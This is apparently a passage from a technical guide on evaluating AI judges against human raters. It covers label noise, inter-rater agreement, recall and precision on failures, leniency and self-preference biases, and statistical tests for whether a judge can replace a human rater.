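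A judge's standard may be much closer to one rater's than to another's, even without training on any rater's labels. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 94.1% of 101 claims and with another on 82.4% of 102 different claims. In 12 of its 18 disagreements with the second annotator, GPT-5.2 rejected a claim the annotator considered supported. The paper suggests that GPT-5.2 was stricter about overstatement, though the two samples may also have differed in difficulty.

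A judge that agrees with human raters more often than they agree with each other may be more accurate than they are, or it may share their mistakes. Raters from outside the team can expose that team's habits, but not a mistake that the whole profession makes. To catch that, the team needs other evidence, such as the text of the current refund policy.

### How disputed answers flatter a judge

If two experts disagree on a pass/fail verdict, any judge will match exactly one of them. A perfect judge and a coin toss therefore get the same average score on disputed answers, and the larger the share of disputed answers in a test set, the closer all judges' scores will be. If two raters are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 18 answers in 100, and only the other 82 can help distinguish a good judge from a bad one.

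Many studies nevertheless compare only two overall figures. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had pairs of people label 90 examples of possible rule violations by a chatbot. The judge's kappa with the annotators was 0.71, within 0.05 of their kappa with each other. Under the simple model, the judge and the annotators are therefore about equally accurate, but they may still make very different mistakes. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the judge's kappa with a human expert was 0.52 on a four-way label, close to the 0.54 between the two experts. Yet when the experts agreed on an item, the judge gave the same label only 44.9% of the time. That figure rose to 85.2% when the paper merged the four labels into two, so most of the disagreement was over the finer distinctions.

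Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, showed the same pattern on a much larger scale. They used MNLI, a set of about 10,000 sentence pairs that five people each had labelled according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, and they took its most common answer over 20 runs. They compared Krippendorff's alpha for different groups of items:

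| Items | Share of items | People with each other | Judge with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than four of the five agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge seems to match people on the whole dataset, but it makes a substantial number of mistakes on the items with the clearest answers. These mistakes don't show in the overall figure because the judge appears to do better than people on the disputed items.

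Part of that advantage comes from an unequal comparison. The judge's alpha measures agreement with the majority of five people, which removes many individual slips, while each person's alpha measures agreement with other individuals. The items were also sorted by whether these same five people agreed, so their agreement has to be low on the disputed items and 1.00 on the unanimous ones. A sixth person would probably not reach 1.00 on the unanimous items.

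In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), five radiologists supplied the reference labels for 500 chest X-rays, and three other radiologists took the same test as the AI models. The paper predicts that an expert will give the majority label about as often as the reference experts did, which means about 100% of the time where the five were unanimous and 60% where they split three to two. The three other radiologists came close, with average accuracies of 95% and 63%.

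On one of the nine findings, whether the X-ray shows a medical device, the gap between people and models depended heavily on how clear the case was. The paper scores both with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. On unanimous cases, the radiologists scored 0.98, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 were more than 0.22 behind. On three-to-two cases, the radiologists fell to 0.72, and the models were about 0.04 ahead. These radiologists had no part in the reference labels, so the models really were weaker on the clear cases.

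In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) made the comparison fairer for AI judges that rated code summaries, commit messages (short notes explaining a change to code) and the readability of code. They scored each human rater against the median of the other human raters, much as they scored the judge against the median of all the human raters. The best judges from three earlier studies all scored below this human baseline overall. Using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as judges did not consistently improve the results.

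On some disputed items, the judges still seemed to do better than people. To see why, He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place and used only the other raters to decide which items were disputed. On code summaries, that human also seemed to do better than the other raters at rating how well a summary covered the code. A judge's lead on disputed items is therefore weak evidence that it is better than people.

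*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.715 between its judge's scores and the average of 16 experts' scores, while pairs of experts had an average correlation of only 0.158. The comparison is unequal because the judge is compared with an average and each expert with another individual. If every pair of experts had correlated at 0.158, one expert would have correlated at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The judge's 0.715 is still higher than 0.34, but the gap is smaller. Correlation also doesn't measure how strict the judge is. On one dimension the correlation was 0.70, although the judge's average score was 3.50 out of 5 and the experts' was 4.59.

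### Judges that beat the raters

Testing whether a judge is more accurate than its raters requires better labels than those raters gave. Researchers usually get them by asking new people to settle the disagreements. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) did this for two datasets of news summaries, in which each summary is labeled for whether the article supports everything it says. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the same summaries, and two people reviewed cases where the models and the original label did not all agree.

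In the smaller dataset, three experts had checked each sentence of 235 summaries. Both models disagreed with the experts' original label on 21 summaries, and the reviewers sided with the models on 15 of them. The paper's counts imply that the final labels matched the experts' original labels on about 91% of summaries, GPT-5 Mini's on 90% and Gemini's on 96%. GPT-5 Mini was therefore about as accurate as the pooled experts, and Gemini was more accurate.

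In the other dataset, the reviewers sided with the models on 55 of the 63 summaries where both models contradicted the label. In 34 of those cases, the models had found an unsupported claim that the original label missed, and the reviewers agreed every time. This fits Yan's claim that human raters miss defects.

However, the reviewers saw the models' explanations, which may have persuaded them. When they couldn't settle a case, it was decided by a vote that included both models' labels. The reviewers also didn't check summaries where the models agreed with the original label, so if that label was wrong, it still counted as correct. Elangovan and colleagues warn that a label from someone who settles disputes is just one more expert's opinion, and might change with a different person.

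An earlier paper, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), estimated that 6 to 21% of the labels in the datasets it examined were wrong. When a language model was more than 95% confident that a human label was wrong, the label was in fact wrong in over two-thirds of cases. Correcting the labels raised the models' measured performance by up to 15%. High model confidence is therefore useful for choosing which labels to recheck, but automatically replacing those labels would introduce errors in up to a third of cases.

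Wrong labels also make good and bad judges look more alike. In the simple model, the difference between two judges' scores against a rater is the true difference in their accuracy multiplied by 2p − 1, where p is the rater's accuracy. With raters who are right 75% of the time, a 10-point lead looks like 5 points.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a small effect of this kind when it compared a judge called JEV with GPT-6 Astra on 350 items from JudgeBench, a test of judges. On the original labels, GPT-6 Astra led by 14.6 points. A person who couldn't see those labels then reviewed the 69 items on which the judges disagreed, and sided with GPT-6 Astra on 57 and with JEV on one. That put the lead at 16.0 points. Under the simple model, if label errors shrank the lead from 16.0 to 14.6 points, about 4% of the original labels would be wrong. Hiding the labels makes this review more convincing than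 one in which reviewers can see what others decided.

### When human agreement is the wrong standard

Some verdicts don't depend on anyone's opinion. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) contrasts judging the quality of a response, where human judgment defines the correct label, with checking whether code runs or a mathematical answer is correct. If the refund policy fixes the amount a customer should get, the team can calculate it and compare it with what the agent paid. The team can still learn something about two experts from how often they agree on the amount, but a judge that gives the same answers as the experts may be repeating their arithmetic errors.

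Human agreement is also a poor standard for work that the raters can't assess reliably. If they are right only 55% of the time, a perfect judge agrees with one of them 55% of the time and a coin toss agrees 50% of the time. A team would need about 400 outputs to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. Adding raters of the same kind improves accuracy slowly. A majority of three would be right 57% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 84%. Even these figures assume that the raters make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they all lack the same knowledge.

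Better options are to find raters with that knowledge, give them more time and the relevant documents, or wait for the outcome. For brain recordings, *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* recommends collecting data on what later happened to patients, judgments from diverse experts, or both.

If raters disagree because they want different things from an answer, p and q have no clear meaning, since there may be no single correct verdict.

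### Judges weaker than the model they grade

A team might accept that its judge makes mistakes and correct for them. The judge grades thousands of outputs, and experts grade a random sample of the same outputs. The difference between the two on that sample shows how lenient or strict the judge is:

estimated pass rate = judge's pass rate on all outputs + (experts' pass rate − judge's pass rate on the sample)

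*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no such correction, if unbiased, can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. This holds however many outputs the judge grades.

How much a judge reduces the need for expert labels depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones. With unlimited judge verdicts, each expert label is as informative as at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels without a judge. Suppose a refund agent succeeds in 90 of 100 conversations, and the judge is right about 90% of the successes and 90% of the failures. The judge then marks 9 of the 10 failures and 9 of the 90 successes as failures, so half of its fail verdicts are wrong. The squared correlation is 0.39, so 100 expert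 labels with the judge's help are as informative as at most about 164 without it.

The proof assumes that scores are pass/fail, that a random sample of outputs is labelled, and that those labels are correct. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, when the team uses the standard correction method. Choosing which outputs to label more cleverly might save more, but in their experiments the saving rarely exceeded a factor of two for the strongest models.

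If judging a task is about as hard as doing it, the limit matters most for new models, because an older model is unlikely to judge more accurately than the new one performs. When judging is much easier, even a weaker model can be an accurate judge. If the judge in the refund example were right 95% of the time, 100 expert labels would be worth about 250. In experiments with a multiple-choice test and with chatbot conversations, the number of labels needed fell by more than half only when strong models judged a much weaker one, and it often fell by much less.

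Without correction, even a judge that agrees with the correct verdicts 90% of the time can overstate or understate an agent's pass rate by up to 10 points. For example, the judge from the previous section that passes every answer gives the agent a pass rate of 100% when the true rate is 90%. If a judge with 90% agreement is too generous to one agent and too harsh on another, it can rank them in the wrong order even when their true pass rates are almost 20 points apart.

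A weak judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge grades questions with two possible answers, using its own answers as the key, and every model answers correctly all the questions the judge does, plus some others. The key is wrong on those other questions, so the judge marks the models' correct answers wrong, and the best model comes last. Real cases are less extreme, but the order changed considerably when Dorner and colleagues graded ten leading models on a multiple-choice test using Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of which were correct.

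The same mathematics applies when the judges are people. If the majority vote of crowdworkers is less accurate than the agent they are grading, the team can't use their verdicts to cut the number of expert labels it needs by more than half.

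## Building a judge and checking it against raters

An AI judge reduces the need for expert labels only if its verdicts are accurate enough. Before measuring that accuracy, a team can improve it through its choice of outputs to label and the instructions it gives the judge.

### Choosing and splitting the outputs

Yan recommends labelling at least 200 outputs, including 50 to 100 failures. The judge's main job is to find failures, and a team can't tell how well it does that from hundreds of labels if only five are failures. If a refund agent gets 3% of conversations wrong, 200 random conversations will contain about six failures, so the team has to find more.

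Yan gets bad answers by having a smaller, weaker model do the same work, because it fails on long inputs and unusual cases much as the real product does. A strong model can also write bad answers on request, but Yan finds their errors either too exaggerated or too subtle. Once the judge's fail verdicts are mostly right, the team can run it on unlabelled outputs and have raters check the ones it marks as failures. This is an efficient way to find material for improving the judge, but it makes a poor test because it leaves out the failures that the judge misses. A weak model's failures may also be easier to spot than a strong model's. The test should therefore include as many failures as possible from the real product, found through customer complaints or by reading conversations at random.

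After labelling, the team splits the set. Yan uses 75% to improve the judge's prompt and holds back 25% as a test. Without a held-out test, the team could keep rewriting the prompt until the judge gets the known answers right, without learning how it handles new ones. The same problem develops more slowly if the team keeps adjusting the prompt after looking at the test results.

Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, held back a larger share of their data for testing. Their judge scored creative work by 280 students, who each designed a news segment based on a short story. They used 100 submissions to revise the judge's prompt and the experts' rubrics, and tested the judge on the other 180. The judge's kappa with the experts was 0.66 on individual items, and its total scores correlated with theirs at 0.88. Errors on separate items partly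 cancel out in a total, so a judge can be good enough to grade a whole submission and still be unreliable on any one item.

### Instructing the judge

Yan builds a separate judge for each criterion and accepts an output only if every judge passes it. If a single judge scores accuracy, tone and length together and then disagrees with the raters, it is hard to tell which criterion caused the disagreement. But the errors of separate judges add up. If five judges each independently fail 5% of good outputs, about 23% of good outputs will fail at least one judge.

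A separate judge for each criterion may not always be necessary, and may matter less than giving specific criteria their own verdicts. In *MKA*, a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional work with drawings, charts and scans, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) had one judge check all of a task's criteria in a single session. Each criterion specified the value or property to look for and received its own pass or fail. Tasks averaged 71 criteria, and the judge still agreed with experts on 96.2% of the verdicts compared.

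The judge also needs an "Unknown" option, because otherwise it has to guess when the evidence is missing. In another part of their study, Globerson and colleagues had people work on a group task with AI teammates, then scored how well the people resolved conflicts and managed the project. Both the raters and the judge could answer "NA" if a conversation offered too little evidence. The judge rated each of the person's turns 20 times, and the result was NA if any of the 20 ratings was NA. The study measured agreement on whether there was enough evidence separately from agreement on the scores. The experts' kappas with each other ranged from 0.45 to 0.64, and the judge's agreement with them was similar. Unknowns are likely to be the hard cases, so a team that leaves them out without reporting how many there were can make its judge look better than it is.

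Examples in the prompt can help explain a criterion, but they can also shift the judge's standard. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that graded answers to questions about videos, varying the share of accepted answers among the examples in its prompt. When at most half of the examples were accepted answers, the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human consensus. When most were accepted answers, its rate was 29.5 points too high on one dataset and 19.5 on the other. Since having mostly rejected answers didn't cause a similar error, a team that can't balance its examples should include more rejected answers than accepted ones.

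For pairwise comparisons, Yan runs the judge twice with the order of the outputs swapped, and records a tie if the verdict changes. This guards against position bias, a preference for whichever output comes first or second. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that this bias has nearly disappeared from recent language models. They also sent the same prompt twice unchanged to measure how often verdicts change by chance. After they subtracted those changes, swapping the answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two models from 2024, but at most 6 in 100 for each of five models from 2026.

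It is still worth running each comparison in both orders. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, including JEV. These models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, and are much cheaper to run. All eight had a position bias, and the worst changed 24 more verdicts in 100 than chance would explain. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the more accurate language models it tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed. Some of those changes may have been due to chance, but a team that runs only one order can get a wrong verdict whether the cause is chance or bias.

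### Recall and precision on failures

*Recall* on failures is the share of bad outputs that the judge marks as failing. *Precision* is the share of the judge's fail verdicts that are correct. Suppose a test set has 200 answers about refunds, of which 50 are bad. The judge fails 40 of the bad answers and 15 of the 150 good ones. Its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and its precision is 40 out of 55, or 73%. It agrees with the reference labels on 175 of the 200 answers, or 87.5%.

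Precision will be lower once the judge is in use, because the team deliberately filled the test set with failures. If only 5% of real answers are bad, 1,000 answers include 50 bad ones, and the judge catches 40 of them. It also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 good ones (10%). Precision drops to 40 out of 135, or about 30%, so most of the answers it flags for review will be good. Recall stays at 80% as long as the real failures are like those in the test. A team should calculate precision for the mix of outputs it expects rather than copy it from the test.

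Yan prioritizes recall while keeping precision decent. Rare but serious failures need a separate recall target, which the judge must meet regardless of its overall agreement with raters. Suppose one refund answer in 500 reveals another customer's address. A judge that misses every such leak loses only 0.2 percentage points of agreement, too little to notice in the results. If missing a leak does as much harm as 100 unnecessary reviews, a judge with 5% precision is still worth running, because it causes only 19 unnecessary reviews for each leak it catches.

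To be 95% confident that the judge catches more than 90% of leaks, the team needs to test it on 29 examples of leaks if it catches them all, or 46 if it misses one. At one leak in 500 answers, finding 29 real examples would take about 14,500 answers. For failures this rare the team will probably have to write most of the examples itself, despite Yan's objection to artificial defects.

### How many failures the test needs

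The 95% margin of error for recall depends on the number of failures in the test, not on the total number of outputs:

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / number of failures)

For a judge with a recall of 80%, it works out like this:

| Failures in the test | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 12 or 13 | ±22 points |
| 25 | ±16 points |
| 50 | ±11 points |
| 100 | ±8 points |
| 250 | ±5 points |

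Yan's minimum of 50 failures would give recall a margin of error of ±11 points if all of them were in the test set, but a test set with 25% of the data would contain only 12 or 13. If the judge catches 10 of 12, a confidence interval better suited to small samples runs from about 55% to 95%. That is just enough to show that the judge beats raters who miss half of the defects, as Yan says tired raters can, but not enough to show that it beats raters who miss a quarter.

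A team that is only rewriting a prompt can reverse the split, using 25% of the outputs to improve the prompt and 75% to test it, because rewriting a prompt takes far fewer examples than training a model. The test would then include 37 or 38 failures and have a margin of about ±13 points. Reducing the margin further requires labeling more failures, and halving it takes four times as many.

### Published comparisons

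GDPval (Patwardhan et al.) reported that its automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If every verdict were a choice between two options and all errors were independent, the formulas from the previous section would put the experts' accuracy at about 82% and the grader's at about 75%. The gap in accuracy would then be about 8 points, larger than the 5-point gap in agreement because the experts' own mistakes shrink the latter.

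GDPval's verdicts have three options. According to the paper's appendix, a verdict counts as 0 if the human's version is better, 0.5 for a tie and 1 if the model's version is better. Agreement is 1 minus the absolute difference between two verdicts, so if one verdict is a tie and the other picks a winner, they count as half an agreement. Tossing a coin to pick the winner would score 50% on average, and calling everything a tie would score at least 50%.

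The figures also aren't corrected for chance. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the human's only 12.5% of the time, so a grader that always chose the human's work would agree with them very often. This helps explain why both agreement figures were highest for the weakest models. The 66% figure leaves out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often couldn't grade or was less likely to grade reliably, for instance because they needed internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts over their grader.

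In *MKA*, the gap is smaller but the difference in accuracy is more striking. For 50 of its tasks, three experts checked the work against the more important criteria without knowing which model had done it. Any two experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, and the judge agreed with an expert 96.2% of the time. By the same formulas, an expert makes about one mistake in 1,000 verdicts and the judge about 37. Singh and colleagues describe the result as 96.4% of the human level of agreement, which is correct but doesn't show how many more mistakes the judge makes.

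The experts agreed so closely because the criteria were mostly factual, such as whether a calculated value was within a stated tolerance. Even with 37 mistakes in 1,000, the judge may be good enough for this work, since its total scores for each task correlated with the experts' at 0.966. The same design might give much lower agreement on criteria such as whether a report is persuasive.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) tested its judge on more subjective work. The benchmark has 615 questions from business school cases, and the judge scores each answer against a checklist based on the instructor's solution. Three people with experience of grading such cases each wrote their own checklist and scored the same ten answers before seeing the judge's checklist and score. The judge and a person gave scores within ten percentage points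 of each other 40% of the time, compared with 46.7% for two people.

With ten answers and three people, there are 30 comparisons of each kind, so the figures appear to be 12 out of 30 and 14 out of 30. A difference of two comparisons is too small to show whether the judge is worse or better than a second rater. The people also used different checklists, so the figures combine disagreement about what a good answer should contain with disagreement about whether the answer contained it. On one answer, their scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

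After seeing the judge's work, the graders preferred its score to their own or called the two equivalent in 74% of cases. That is encouraging, but the judge's written reasoning may have swayed them.

### Judges that are too lenient

In the business benchmark, the judge's scores were on average 6.4 points higher than the human graders'. That is nearly as large as the 6.8-point gap between the best and worst of the three models in the main comparison. If the judge inflates every model's score by the same amount, the ranking is still right, but the two leading models' scores of 87% and 88% are probably higher than the graders would have given.

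A single agreement figure doesn't show which way a judge errs, so a team should count wrong passes and wrong fails separately. The *MKA* judge passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts failed, but failed only 2.1% of those they passed. Its overall pass rate was only one point too high, because the experts passed about two-thirds of the criteria and the two kinds of error partly cancel.

Leniency can be worse when the judge has to read an agent's transcript. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 transcripts of agents operating computers and phones. Three people labelled each transcript, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreements. The judges passed unsuccessful trials far more often than they failed successful ones. They were most easily misled when the agent announced that it had finished the task, so a refund judge needs to check the database as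 well as the conversation. On 284 hard transcripts, most of which had divided the human annotators, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%.

Correlation doesn't measure how strict a judge is, so *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judges for agreement as well as correlation, using 1,994 answers that three people had scored. The scores of 36 judges correlated strongly with people's, but nine of those judges then failed the agreement test.

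*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a formula for how a judge's errors distort a pass rate. For defects, it is:

reported defect rate = true defect rate × recall + (1 − true defect rate) × false alarm rate

The false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that the judge fails. The refund judge described earlier has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, so if 3% of answers are bad, it reports a defect rate of about 12%. If the company requires a defect rate below 5% for release, the agent will never pass with this judge. Yan estimates that 400 outputs with a 3% defect rate give a margin of ±1.7 points, but that margin covers only sampling error, not the judge's errors.

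*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using a human-labeled set to estimate how often the judge passes wrong answers and how often it fails right ones, then using those two rates to estimate a model's true accuracy from the judge's scores. In its example, a judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. This judge overstates the accuracy of any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates it for any model above that. It also shrinks the difference between two models, so a true gap of 20 points looks like 12.

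When failures are rare, a small error in the judge's estimated false alarm rate can greatly change the corrected defect rate. If the refund judge reports a defect rate of 12.1%, the corrected rate is 3% if the team believes the false alarm rate is 10%, but 7% if it believes the false alarm rate is 7%. A test with 150 good answers can't reliably distinguish between those two false alarm rates. For rare failures, it is usually better to have people check the answers that the judge fails and a random sample of those it passes.

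### Favouring its own family, or a style

A judge may prefer outputs from models made by the same developer. The GDPval grader is based on OpenAI's GPT-5, and it agreed less often with experts on outputs from strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to models' known tendency to favour their own responses. Strong models' work is also harder to compare with a human's, which lowers agreement between the experts themselves. But the grader came closer to the experts' level of agreement with each other when it judged models from other developers.

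Singh and colleagues avoided favouring Google's models by using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as their judge. They see no sign that it favours OpenAI, since GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models they compared. That is weak evidence, because a judge can favour a model that still comes last. Calculating the difference between the judge's scores and the experts' scores separately for each model would be more convincing, because it would show whether the judge overrates OpenAI's models more than the others.

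Length and tone can also sway a judge. Lukassen and colleagues took pairs of correct answers, one clearer than the other, and had GPT-4-Turbo pad one of them or rewrite it in an emotional tone. The five judges from 2026 chose the clearer answer 94 to 98% of the time before these changes and 77 to 84% afterwards. Some of that drop may be reasonable, because an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear.

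The length bias had also reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored padded answers higher, while the newer judges scored them lower, even when the padded answer was still the better one. A team that follows older advice to correct for a preference for long answers could therefore make its judge worse.

To test its own judge, a team can change the length or tone of some outputs without changing their content, and count how many verdicts change. It should also rerun the judge on the unchanged outputs to see how many verdicts change by chance. In pairwise comparisons, it should change the better output in some pairs and the worse output in others. Lukassen and colleagues showed why by adding invented citations to answers. The accuracy of a typical typed decision model rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer, and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. The models avoided answers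 with these citations, which would look like good judgment in a test that added them only to worse answers.

### Judges that agree with each other

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested whether models treat opposing political views even-handedly, using 1,350 pairs of prompts that approach the same topic from opposite sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. On a subsample, it agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar evaluation.

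Anthropic concludes that the models were more consistent than people, but doesn't report how often the models agreed with people. The models could be consistent because they apply the criteria accurately, or because they learned similar political assumptions from similar training data.

Most of the pairs also got the same verdict. The six models tested averaged about 90% for even-handedness. If each grader called that share of the subsample even-handed, two graders would agree on about 81% of pairs by chance, and 92% agreement would give a kappa a little under 0.6. The kappa for people can't be calculated without knowing how often they called pairs even-handed.

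Using GPT-5 as a second grader is still useful because it tests whether the Claude grader favoured other Claude models. The two graders' even-handedness scores for the models had a correlation of 0.86, which is somewhat reassuring. With so few models, though, one very low score, such as Llama 4's 66%, can produce a high correlation almost by itself.

Patel and colleagues ran a similar check with three judges from different developers. All three ranked the models in the same order overall, but they gave identical rankings on only 35% of individual questions. The choice among these judges is therefore unlikely to affect the overall ranking, though an error shared by all three still could.

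Judges seem to share errors. In experiments by Lukassen and colleagues, language models and typed decision models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. Some emotional rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict, and others changed almost none. The researchers note that only human judgments of the same items could show whether the judges were wrong or the rewrites had made the answers worse.

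Shared errors also limit how much a panel of judges can improve on a single judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that majority voting did not reliably help, because the judges' votes weren't independent. In the paper's statistical model, a majority vote of three judges that are each right 80% of the time is right 90% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 82% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A team that can afford three judges may do better to run one and spend the rest on human labels.

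## Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Human labels are expensive, so a team will want to know when a judge can supply some of them instead. The agreement figures in the last section aren't enough to tell, because any measured gap between a judge and a rater is partly due to chance, and someone has to decide how large a gap would matter.

### Why the test needs a margin

In the business-school benchmark of Patel and colleagues, a judge and a person gave similar scores in 12 of 30 comparisons, and two people did so in 14 of 30. An ordinary significance test would have found no significant difference even if the judge and the person had given similar scores in only 7 of 30, half the human figure. Labeling fewer outputs makes such a test more likely to miss a real difference, so a worse judge can more easily appear as good as a person.

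A replacement test starts from the opposite assumption, that the judge is worse than a rater by more than a stated margin. The judge passes only if the data make that unlikely, so too little data now makes it harder to pass. Medical researchers call this design a non-inferiority test and use it to check, for example, whether a cheaper drug works nearly as well as an established one.

The margin has to be above zero. With no margin and the usual 5% significance level, a judge exactly as good as a rater would pass only about 5% of the time, however many outputs the team labelled. The size of the margin is a practical decision about how much agreement the team would give up for faster and cheaper labels. The team should choose it before seeing the judge's results, because almost any judge can pass with a large enough margin.

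### The rule from essay scoring

Testing companies faced this problem before language models existed. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, set out guidelines for using machine scores alongside human ones in high-stakes exams. They worked at ETS, which runs the TOEFL. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, also from ETS, list three thresholds from that work that became common practice:

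- The machine's scores should have a correlation or a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.70 with a human rater's. This kappa counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement.
- That agreement should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters. ETS calls the drop "degradation".
- The machine's average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average, which rules out a machine that ranks essays well but is too generous to all of them.

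The degradation rule is an early version of a replacement margin. Under this rule, if two raters correlate at 0.85, a machine has to correlate with a rater at more than 0.75. Besides agreement, Williamson and colleagues wanted evidence on how machine scores relate to independent measures of ability, whether they generalize to other tasks, and how they affect subgroups of test-takers.

A fixed margin of 0.10 is a problem because its strictness depends on how well the raters agree. A machine's correlation with one rater equals its correlation with the "true" score (the average that a very large number of raters would give) multiplied by the square root of the correlation between two raters. Suppose a machine correlates with the true scores at 0.75. If the raters are careless and correlate with each other at only 0.40, the machine correlates with a rater at 0.47 and shows no degradation. If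 the raters are careful and correlate at 0.80, the same machine reaches 0.67 and fails, because it is 0.13 below the raters.

Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, used simulated scores for 10,000 responses to show that degradation, the difference between human agreement and a system's agreement with humans, depends on which raters are used. When they compared one system with pairs of raters of differing consistency, degradation ranged from −0.05 to −0.30, although the system's scores never changed. When they compared different systems with different pairs of raters, some nearly perfect systems ranked below mediocre ones on this measure.

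The 0.70 threshold stops a poor machine from passing just because its raters were careless, but it can also exclude a good one. If two raters correlate at less than 0.49, even a perfect machine can't be expected to reach a correlation of 0.70 with one of them.

Loukina and colleagues recommend a measure that estimates how well a machine predicts the true score, after removing the raters' random errors. It requires two human ratings for at least some responses and has no agreed pass mark. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test item on which this measure was only 0.25, although the weighted kappa was 0.86 and the average scores almost matched.

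### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the judge with each rater in turn, using the other raters as the standard. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

Suppose three refund experts, A, B and C, each mark the same 100 answers. The team first holds out A. For each answer, it counts how many of the other two experts agree with A and how many agree with the judge. Say A matches them better on 12 answers, the judge matches them better on 8, and the other 80 are ties. Ties count for both sides, so the judge does at least as well as A on 88% of answers, and A does at least as well as the judge on 92%.

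The test then subtracts a margin from A's 92% before comparing it with the judge's 88%. With a margin of 0.2, the judge's score has to be significantly higher than 72%. A paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.001, so the judge beats A. With a margin of 0.1, the score has to be significantly higher than 82%. The p-value is then about 0.09, so the judge does not beat A.

The team repeats the comparison for B and C. With three comparisons, a poor judge has three chances to win by luck, so the team applies a standard correction that makes each win harder. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters, here two of the three.

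Calderon and colleagues use a margin of 0.1 when the raters are crowdworkers, 0.15 when they are trained, and 0.2 when they are experts. They reason that when raters are expensive, it is worth giving up more agreement to replace them. This makes the test most lenient where the human labels are likely to be best. If three experts agreed on all 100 answers, a judge that contradicted them on 13 would still pass with a margin of 0.2. With a margin of 0.1, it could contradict them on at most 5.

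In the experiments, six models from 2024 labelled ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some version of the prompt. The results also varied between criteria within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A refund judge that passed on accuracy could therefore still fail on politeness.

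When failures are rare, a useless judge can pass the basic test. Suppose three experts, A, B and C, each fail 10 of 100 answers, any two of them share 5 of those failures, and all three share 3. A judge that passes every answer beats A on the 3 answers that only A failed, loses on the 3 that all three failed, and ties on the other 94. The same happens with B and C, so the judge passes the test easily, even with a margin of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for imbalanced labels, which a team looking for rare failures should use.

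### Requiring the judge to look like a person

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter standard, the Statistical Turing Test. The test calculates Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, for a group of raters, then recalculates it with the judge in place of each rater in turn. The judge passes if the average change is within a margin in either direction, so it fails if it makes the group noticeably more or less consistent.

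To set the margin, the team calculates alpha for two separate groups of raters who labelled the same items, then multiplies the difference between the two alphas by a fraction such as 0.5. This bases the margin on a real difference between groups of people, but with only two groups, that difference can be large or small by chance.

GPT-4o mini took the test on two sets of 100 items. On film ratings, alpha was 0.199 with and without the model, and the model passed. On the truthfulness of political statements, alpha was 0.098 for people alone and 0.100 with the model, but the model failed because the estimates were too uncertain.

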